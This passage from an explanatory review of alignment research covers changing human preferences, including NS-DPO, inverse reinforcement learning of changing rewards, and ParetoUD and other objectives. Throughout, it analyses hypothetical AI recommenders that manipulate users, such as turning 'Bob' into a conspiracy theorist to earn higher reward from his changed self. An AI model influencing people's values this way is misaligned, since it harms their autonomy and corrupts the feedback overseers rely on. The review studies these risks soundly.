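If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, stability is 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

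A person can be unstable in one way and stable in the other. Someone who always weighs the features in the same way may keep reversing on close calls. Someone who starts to care more about dependent children may answer the six repeated comparisons as before but decide many other cases differently. The researchers split participants at the median of each measure:

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
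|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Some of the overlap between the two measures may come from the method. Sixty noisy answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so a person who often reverses their answers will seem to have different models in different sessions even if their weights never change. This uncertainty alone wouldn't make stability fall with time, so the weak decline is better evidence of real change. But sessions further apart usually have more sessions between them, so the decline could reflect practice at the task instead of the passing of time.

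Instability also made people harder to predict. With a separate Bradley–Terry network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. For people unstable on both measures, networks trained on one session got worse at predicting later answers in three of the four sessions tested.

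People with stable answers tended to put increasing weight on the feature that already mattered most to them. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system might reasonably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but that choices alone can't distinguish them. The study also provides little evidence about influence, because nobody was trying to change the participants' minds. Completing all five sessions took only eight days on average, so larger changes over months remain possible.

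### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

Judgments of chatbot replies may be less stable than judgments about kidneys. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases, with 74% agreement when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and some of the mismatches may be comparisons that the person called a tie the second time.

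Ghafouri and colleagues looked at why such ratings differ, using a public dataset called PRISM. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same prompt and reply more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these came from people with no real opinion and 14 from people who had made up an opinion on the spot. Four seemed to come from confusion about the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled preference.

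In one case, an annotator gave a chatbot's routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. A change in the annotator's values is very unlikely to explain such different scores for a greeting. That judgment depends on what was being rated, since the same three scores for a reply about abortion could have come from someone who was changing their mind. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

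Random noise mostly averages out when developers pool labels, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that changes in annotators' state that shift labels in one direction do not. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a reassuring reply. That reply's share of wins then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many labels there are. If the two replies would otherwise have tied, the fitted reward gap between them is about 0.12.

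Training can amplify this gap. If training penalizes departures from the initial policy with strength λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of the reassuring reply by e^(0.12/λ). At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

### Giving recent labels more weight

Developers who know when people gave their labels can include time in the reward model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the scores depend on the time t:

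P(a preferred to a′ | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

Here x is the prompt, and a and a′ are two replies. If the scores could change without limit, last year's labels would carry no information about today's preferences. Son and colleagues assume a limit on the total change and estimate only the scores at the current time T, by minimising

L(r) = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) log σ(r(x_i, a_i, T) − r(x_i, a_i′, T)), summed over all labels i

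In label i, the person preferred a_i to a_i′ at time t_i. The logarithm is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for predicting a label badly. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces that penalty for older labels. With γ = 0.8, the latest batch counts in full, the one before it counts for 80% and the one before that for 64%. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches the ordinary one, which weights all labels equally.

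The method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), applies these weights to DPO, a common technique that trains a language model on preference labels without first fitting a separate reward model.

Suppose Bob labels ten equal batches of comparisons between conspiracy content and doing nothing, and becomes a conspiracy theorist just before the seventh. At γ = 0.8, the ten batches' weights add up to 4.46, and the four batches he labels after the change make up 2.95 of that.

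| Weighting | Influenced Bob's share of the weight | Fitted score for content minus score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All batches count equally | 40% | −0.41 |
| Discount of 0.8 | 66% | 0.67 |

The unweighted model still recommends what Bob wanted for the first six batches. The weighted model has switched to recommending what he wants now, although most of the labels contradict it.

When nothing has changed, weighting makes the average less precise. The weighted average of these ten batches is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 7.3 batches. However many batches the developers collect, it can never be more precise than an ordinary average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 9 batches.

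The right discount depends on how much preferences have changed. In their theoretical analysis, Son and colleagues set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the limit on total change, d is the number of features that determine the scores, and T is the number of time steps. With d = 8 and T = 100, γ is 0.95 if B = 2 and 0.90 if B = 8. But the analysis treats B as known, and developers usually collect dated labels partly to find out how much people have changed. For a given B, the bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

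#### The experiments

The language-model experiments used Llama-2-7B and simulated preference changes over 100 time steps. In one set, one reward model supplied the labels until another replaced it at step 51, 66 or 81. When the change came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary methods learned the old preferences. Across the experiments with sudden changes, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on current preferences than ordinary methods. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO.

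The labels in another dataset shifted gradually from US survey answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for the ordinary methods. Telling the model the date in its prompt, without weighting the labels, barely helped.

No person changed their mind in any of these experiments. Every test also treated the latest labels as correct, so the results show that NS-DPO can recover recent preferences but not whether those are the right ones to recover. *Controllable AI* (2026) nevertheless presents this weighting as a remedy for an outdated learned reward.

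### When the latest state is the wrong target

Son and colleagues compare their objective to fixed-state reward, with the present as the chosen state, and to initial reward, because people will later use a system that reflects their past preferences. This fairly describes a single round of training, because the labels have already been collected.

Repeated training is more worrying. Suppose the deployed recommender changed Bob's evaluations, and the developers retrain it on his last ten batches of labels. With equal weights, the labels he gave after the change form a majority only once they fill six of the ten batches. With a discount of 0.8 per batch, they carry 55% of the weight after three. Discounting older labels is meant to help the system keep up with users, but it also means the system learns the results of its own influence sooner.

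A person's latest state can be a bad guide even when the AI did not cause it. An annotator's last labels before going home may be their most careless. Alice asked her assistant to ignore her future requests for fast food, and a system that favours recent labels would give those requests the most weight. If Diana is tired every evening and energised every morning, the same system would favour whichever preferences she had when the developers stopped collecting data.

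Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting for legitimate changes of mind and noise-resistant training for random ones. This is sensible, but choosing between the methods requires knowing which kind of change occurred.

### Treating the change as learning

Another approach is to model why behaviour changed. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, assume that a person has fixed preferences and is still learning how to satisfy them. For each candidate reward function, their algorithm works out what someone with that reward function would have learned so far and how likely they would be to take the next observed action. It updates the candidate's probability after each action.

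In their simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. Suppose both fruits are equally likely whichever button they press. Someone who knows this will press at random and reveal nothing about their tastes. But a learner who presses A and gets an apple may think the button caused it. If they like apples and now value A at 1 and B at 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that they press A again. If they dislike apples and value A at −1, the chance is 27%. An observer who started at 50% and sees them press A again should now be 73% confident that they like apples, because the learner's mistake about the buttons makes their choice depend on their tastes.

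Giles and Chan also tested observers that made wrong assumptions about the demonstrator. Their simulated grid world had 25 possible reward functions, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 4%. An observer that treated a learner's behaviour as already settled did barely better than that, even after 181 demonstrations. An observer that correctly assumed learning but got a detail of the learning process wrong usually did much better. With one type of learner, for example, it gave the true function a probability of at least 20% in most of the settings they tried. All the demonstrators were simulated, so it is unclear how well such models describe people.

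Later methods require less detail about how the person learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the learner's changing policy from a few samples of behaviour at different times, then fits a reward function to those estimates. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can recover under two broader assumptions.

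The weaker assumption is that the learner's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, eventually shrinks to zero. In a problem with only one situation, the observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last action is best. But under this assumption, no method can guarantee learning the full reward function. A viewer who settles on thrillers shows that they like thrillers most, but not how much they would mind a comedy. The stronger assumption is that the learner keeps choosing every option with a probability that depends on the option's estimated score, and that these estimates approach the true scores. The observer can then also infer the gaps between scores from how often the learner chooses each option.

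All of this work assumes that the true reward function stays the same while the person learns. The rule of predicting Bob's last action would therefore imply that he had wanted conspiracy content all along and that his first six of ten batches were mistakes. Assuming a fixed reward function makes learning identifiable, but it also rules out the possibility that someone changed what he wanted.

### Rewards that change with time

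Animal research has tried the opposite assumption, that the reward itself changes. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, inferred changing rewards from the paths of mice in a maze with 127 positions. They wrote the reward at position s and time t as

r_t(s) = Σ α_k,t u_k(s), summed over k = 1, …, K

Each u_k is a fixed map of how rewarding each position is, and α_k,t is the weight of that map at time t. The weights follow a random walk with small steps, so they change gradually. For 50 time steps and two maps, representing the reward this way reduces the number of unknowns from 6,350 to 354.

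For thirsty mice in a maze with a water port, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on home. The water map had a high weight when a mouse entered, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For mice that weren't thirsty, in a maze without water, the method found a home map and a map that rewarded exploring. For both groups, it predicted unseen paths much better than two standard methods with fixed rewards.

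Ashwood and colleagues attribute the shift from water to home to the mice drinking their fill and getting tired. This is very plausible, but the algorithm's only data were the paths the mice took. The researchers knew the mice were thirsty because they had restricted their water. They also analysed only groups of similar paths, which happened to leave out roughly the first 25 runs by each mouse, when the animals were still learning the maze. Much of the explanation for the changing weights therefore came from the researchers' knowledge of the experiment.

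Neither the mouse's paths nor comparisons of Bob's options can reveal a constant added to all the rewards at one moment. So even a perfect record of Bob's changing priorities wouldn't show whether he was better off before or after his conversion.

Several later papers improved on parts of this approach. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models behaviour as combinations of reusable patterns and applies this to freely moving mice, but it can recover rewards only in simpler, discrete settings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks rewards that jump at unknown times. Its algorithm uses a constant step size, so new evidence can always move the estimate.

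*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the problem that infinitely many changing rewards may explain the same behaviour. One of its solutions is to choose the explanation with the fewest switches. This rule will tend to make an ambiguous record look like a few abrupt changes, whereas assuming that the reward follows a random walk with small steps will make it look like gradual drift. Someone studying how quickly a chatbot changes its users could therefore reach a conclusion that comes from the chosen assumption and not from the data.

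### The same record with different causes

Bob's switch before the seventh batch has at least three possible explanations. He may have read new arguments and changed his mind, he may have grown tired of the task and started picking the livelier option, or the recommender may have changed his preferences. If all three predict the same labels at the same times, more dated labels of the same kind won't distinguish them.

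Tracking evaluations over time can distinguish between explanations for a change only if they predict different patterns. Tiredness should build up during a session and lessen after a night's sleep, while a change of mind should persist the next day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift within sessions, after runs of distressing prompts and around changes to the annotators' instructions. They accept that such patterns can't identify the cause on their own.

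Manipulation is harder to detect this way because it has no characteristic timing. A sound argument and a misleading one can both change someone's mind in an afternoon, and both effects can last for years. To find out whether the recommender was responsible, developers would need a record of what it showed Bob and, ideally, a comparison with similar people randomly assigned to a different system. That could establish that the recommender changed Bob's evaluations, but it wouldn't establish manipulation, because he might have learned something true from it.

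Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This could work well for tired annotators, who can report that they were tired, but it would help less with Influenced Bob, who would sincerely report that he had learned the truth.

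## Choosing the evaluating state on purpose

Developers who can't establish why Bob changed still have to train their system on somebody's evaluations. Carroll and colleagues examine three objectives that don't require developers to judge whether Bob was right to change. Each one compares the AI with the inaction policy, which always does nothing, so developers do need to know how things would have gone without the AI.

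### The person who would have existed anyway

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the state the person would have been in at that time if the AI had done nothing:

U_NS(ξ) = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here π_noop is the inaction policy. The inner sum weights each cognitive state by its probability under that policy, because a person might develop in several ways. If Alice has a 70% chance of losing interest in her diet by June without the AI, her uninterested state gets 70% of the weight in June.

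Natural-shifts reward avoids the lock-in that initial reward causes when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. It uses influenced Bob's scores at step 1 and natural Bob's from step 2, so the AI shows him content once and then stops. The AI also can't gain by changing who judges it, since its actions don't affect the weights.

However, the way someone would have developed without the AI may not be worth aiming for. Suppose a friend would have permanently turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist at step 5, but the AI talks him out of it. From step 6 onwards, natural-shifts reward still uses the scores he would have given as a conspiracy theorist, so the best policy shows him conspiracy content even though he now hates it. Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life, does no better than under initial reward. Without a push he would never become a poet, so the reward uses the scores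 of his ambitious state at every step, and the AI pushes him to become one.

Constrained real-time reward leaves Derek alone. It maximises ordinary real-time reward, but only over policies that don't alter how the person's states develop:

maximise E[U_RT(ξ)] subject to P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

The constraint addresses the main objection to real-time reward, because the AI can no longer raise its score by making the person easier to please. It can still choose among actions that please people without changing them, such as recommending one of two films that would have no lasting effect on the viewer.

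But the constraint also forbids good influence. A tutor violates it if a pupil comes to enjoy maths, and a therapy chatbot violates it if its user recovers sooner than they would have alone. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy.

### When every self agrees

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues also propose, allows influence if every reachable state of the person agrees that the result is no worse than inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score that state θ would give to policy π. A policy has to meet two conditions:

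- Unambiguous desirability (the "UD"): EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable state θ.
- Pareto efficiency: no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good according to every state and better according to at least one.

For Bob, only inaction qualifies. If the AI shows content at k of H steps, natural Bob's total is 10H − 110k, which for any k above zero is less than the 10H he gives to inaction. Influenced Bob would much prefer the content, but natural Bob's lower rating is enough to rule it out.

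ParetoUD does permit action in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can persuade Taylor to do either. While undecided, Taylor would be equally happy with either career, but would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher. No policy is best under all three sets of preferences, but staying undecided is the worst outcome under each. Persuading Taylor to take up either career therefore satisfies ParetoUD, and inaction fails the efficiency condition.

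Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which would make the rule close to trivial. Taylor's case shows that inaction is guaranteed to satisfy only the first condition, though they are probably right that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. The rule also doesn't choose between the two careers, so an arbitrary tie-break in the software would decide which one Taylor pursues. Carroll and colleagues suggest using a method from social choice theory to share the gains fairly among the selves.

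An advantage of ParetoUD is that it never compares scores from different states. Adding 1,000 to every score Bob gives while influenced raises his totals for content and for inaction equally, so the verdict stays the same. The person who scores everything 20 points higher while influenced, but always prefers inaction, is safe for the same reason. Developers don't need to know the constant offset between states, which comparisons can't reveal, but they do need to know how the person would evaluate every policy in every reachable state.

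But suppose the AI could also persuade Taylor that being stuck was the best life of all. This adds a fourth reachable state, in which Taylor prefers inaction, so the veto now rules out both careers, even if the AI never uses this ability. ParetoUD may therefore allow a system to do less for people when it has more ways of changing them.

Unanimity can also permit too much. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day and has reachable states in which he wants two, three or four. In all of those states he would rather drink two units than one, so ParetoUD rules out leaving him alone, and it accepts a policy of making him anxious about dehydration. His resulting unhappiness doesn't count against the policy, because it appears only when scores from different states are compared.

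### What counts as doing nothing

All three objectives depend on the inaction policy, which is easy to define for an AI trainer that can keep quiet but much harder for a chatbot, since silence is hardly a neutral response to someone in distress. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content face the same difficulty. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers have compared recommenders with reverse chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all.

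The choice of what counts as inaction can reverse the result. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If they had treated clickbait as inaction, constrained real-time reward would have required the AI to disillusion its users, because users would have become disillusioned under that baseline.

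ParetoUD is just as sensitive. Suppose Bob's platform already shows him conspiracy content at every step, and the developers of its next recommender use the current one as their baseline. Influenced Bob scores that baseline at 100H. Leaving out the content at even one step lowers his total by 200, so he vetoes any change and ParetoUD requires conspiracy content at every step. Bob's psychology and scores are the same as before. This is a practical problem because a company has far more data about its current product than about a world without it.

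Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify which baseline a developer should use.

### The same mathematics with opposite answers

Even a perfect baseline would leave another problem. In their Claim 1, Carroll and colleagues argue that a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP may have exactly one right solution that nobody could identify from its mathematical structure. Their evidence is that Bob's decision problem is mathematically identical to the one faced by Diana, the tired woman on the couch.

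Suppose the AI should follow the evaluations Bob makes in his natural state and Diana makes when energised. It should then leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the mathematics can produce both results. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximises real-time or final reward gets Diana off the couch but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under initial reward, natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, the AI leaves Bob alone but also leaves Diana on the couch.

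The argument doesn't apply to a rule that mentions conspiracy theories by name, and Carroll and colleagues accept that a developer could write one for an example this small. They are more concerned about systems like social media recommenders, which may affect people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. Nobody could write a suitable exception for every kind of influence these systems might have.

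The argument also works only for readers who want different answers in the two cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, since she may be right not to want anyone bothering her. Someone who would leave both people alone has no reason to give up ParetoUD because of these cases.

A deeper reply is that the description is incomplete. If Bob's case differs from Diana's, the difference should appear in the situation or the scores, and a model that omits it was flawed from the start. Carroll and colleagues answer that eliciting everything relevant from people, especially as numbers, would be very hard in practice. They add that even perfectly accurate scores might coincide, because Bob's 100 and Diana's 100 may not mean the same thing.

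The reply seems right in principle. If the description of the situation included whether the AI's messages were true, the two cases would no longer match. A richer description would give developers more information to base their decision on, but they would still have to decide that truth matters and write an objective that uses it.

The formalism's reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) scores an action and its effect on the outside situation, but not the change from one cognitive state to another. So when Diana is tired, she can report that she doesn't want a nudge, but not that she would be glad to end up energised. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people directly evaluate changes in their own cognitive state.

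People do have opinions of this kind. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. The researchers coded the views that people expressed, so the other 82% didn't necessarily approve of influence. Asking people about influence would help to distinguish Diana from natural Bob, who would presumably be appalled at his conversion. But influenced Bob would be delighted, so developers would again have to choose between the two Bobs.

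### Choosing on behalf of several selves

Philosophers have long discussed how people should make decisions that will change their values. Carroll and colleagues summarise two positions from Derek Parfit's work. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to those they will have later. According to the self-interest theory, they should do whatever will be best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want today. Carroll and colleagues liken the present-aim theory to initial reward, perhaps with a new plan whenever the person's aims change. They find the self-interest theory harder to translate because it doesn't define "best in the long run". Parfit also doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from outside time, since every evaluation is made at a particular moment.

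Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that the psychological connections that make someone the same person over time are a matter of degree, and that past commitments bind less when those connections are weak. On this view, Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order fast food should count for more after a week than after twenty years. Initial reward instead gives the request full weight for as long as the interaction lasts.

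Government "nudges" raise a question closer to that of an AI assistant, because somebody else is influencing the person. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the "as judged by themselves" test, which accepts a nudge if people later consider themselves better off. Carroll and colleagues credit the test to L. A. Paul and Sunstein, but Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that Paul and Sunstein raised the problem of changed values as an objection to it. The test uses the judgment people would make with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational biases, but these conditions don't undo a change that the nudge made to their values.

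An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this idea to AI policies with many steps. Pettigrew shows that simple agreement isn't enough, using two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child:

| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
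| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Both keep their original values if they don't adopt. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes the repaired test. But this person would have valued their life at 120 if they hadn't adopted, and they value it at 12 after adopting. ParetoUD would also allow the nudge, for the same reason it allows the AI to make the thirsty man anxious.

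Pettigrew's own solution, described in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat a person who faces such a choice as a group. The self who makes the decision acts for all the past, present and future selves, and should use a weighted average of their values. Suppose the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4. For the unhappy parent, adoption is then worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining child-free. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate only if such averages favour it both before and after, so this nudge would not be legitimate.

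This test isn't always stricter than the simpler one. With the same weights, adoption is worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38 to the happy parent, against 12 for remaining child-free, so the nudge passes even though this person doesn't currently want a child. It would pass with any weight above about 3% on the future self, because that self values parenthood so highly. Pettigrew accepts this result, but others may see it as the sort of interference the test should prevent.

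The weights offer a way to tell Bob and Diana apart. Over H steps, natural Bob values constant conspiracy content at −100H, and influenced Bob values it at 100H. If the AI leaves Bob alone, he values that life at 10H. Showing him the content scores higher than leaving him alone only if natural Bob puts more than 55% of the weight on his influenced selves. He is unlikely to do this, and Pettigrew would let him give no weight to a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent. Tired Diana's threshold is also 55%, but she might be happy to exceed it if she sees her energised self as the person she really is.

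The method protects Bob less well if he has been a conspiracy theorist all his life. If the AI keeps showing him content, all his selves are influenced and value that life at 100H. If the AI leaves him alone, none of his selves values the result at more than 10H. The content therefore passes Pettigrew's test, and Bob never becomes natural. ParetoUD would prevent this, because it counts natural Bob's evaluation even if natural Bob never exists.

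Pettigrew's method also needs the common scale that ParetoUD avoids. Suppose we rescale each self's values so that the worse option counts as 0 and the better one as 1. Every self of the unhappy parent then gives parenthood 1 and a child-free life 0, and the nudge passes the test it failed before. As with real-time reward, we can't tell from comparisons within each state which scale is right.

Many people have never thought about how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew would allow a government to nudge them only with strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favour the nudge. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' goals for them, and he suggests that the same objection applies to anyone with great power over a person's life. The developer of a chatbot that someone confides in every day may well have such power.

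Paul argued in 2014 that decisions that change the self have no rational basis. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's answer a significant step forward, but report that Paul later found it unconvincing. They worry that even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if a person resets them at every decision. They also find it unclear how to separate the weights from the values. Natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist one day, in which case a low weight counts the same opinion twice.

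### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran propose a different target, constructive alignment. They argue that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so alignment should govern how preferences form as well as satisfy the preferences that result. Their model separates a person's preferences from their beliefs, and divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates what the AI does from how the product presents it, since designers control much of the presentation.

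The system maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being over the whole interaction, subject to five constraints. The last column of the table below applies each constraint to an AI that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

| Constraint | What it requires | Does Bob's conversion pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | Yes, if his whole outlook changes together |
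| Reflective endorsement | Little regret about the interaction, judged from the person's final state | Yes |
| Bounded influence | Limited and gradual departure from a baseline | No, if the limits are tight |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape preferences | No, if the content is false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what they want | Depends on how developers measure options |

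Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because influenced Bob has no regrets. Epistemic integrity is more promising. It can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since a nudge to exercise needn't give her any false beliefs. But someone has to set a standard of evidence, and influenced Bob would certainly dispute it. Requiring epistemic integrity also wouldn't stop an AI from giving someone a taste for gambling without telling them anything untrue.

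The constraint on influence relaxes the strict equality in constrained real-time reward. With π for the AI's policy and π_0 for a baseline policy, it requires

Σ_t d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π_0]) ≤ B

where d measures distance and B is the total amount of influence allowed. A second limit applies to the distance at each step. This would let a tutor make maths more enjoyable, provided the change wasn't too large or too fast. As written, though, it compares only averages. Suppose someone would have stayed at 0 on a political scale, and a recommender has an equal chance of moving them to −1 or +1. Their expected position is still 0, so the formula registers no influence. Carroll and colleagues' constraint would catch this, because it compares the full probabilities.

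Kanwal and Tran recognise that one baseline won't suit every product. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for educational software, and that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They leave open how to choose the baseline, how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance and factual error, and how much conflict, regret or influence to allow. They don't provide a training method or any experiments. Their objective still relies on an estimate of true well-being, which developers would have to build from the behaviour and feedback of people in particular states.

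Other recent proposals say more about what a good account of preference change should achieve than about how to build one. Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Initial reward violates the second requirement whenever it locks someone into their initial values. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests ignoring changes that come from mental shortcuts, but this wouldn't settle Bob's case, because he may have studied his conspiracy theory carefully. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) calls for frameworks that treat values as changing over the long term and involve many interacting agents.

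*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a problem even for developers who have chosen a good evaluating state. AI can create situations that people's existing concepts don't fit. Someone with firm views on honesty before chatbots existed may have had no view on whether a condolence letter is sincere if a chatbot wrote it. The paper argues that retraining on new preferences won't solve this, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people who receive a few such letters will probably find words for what they think of them.
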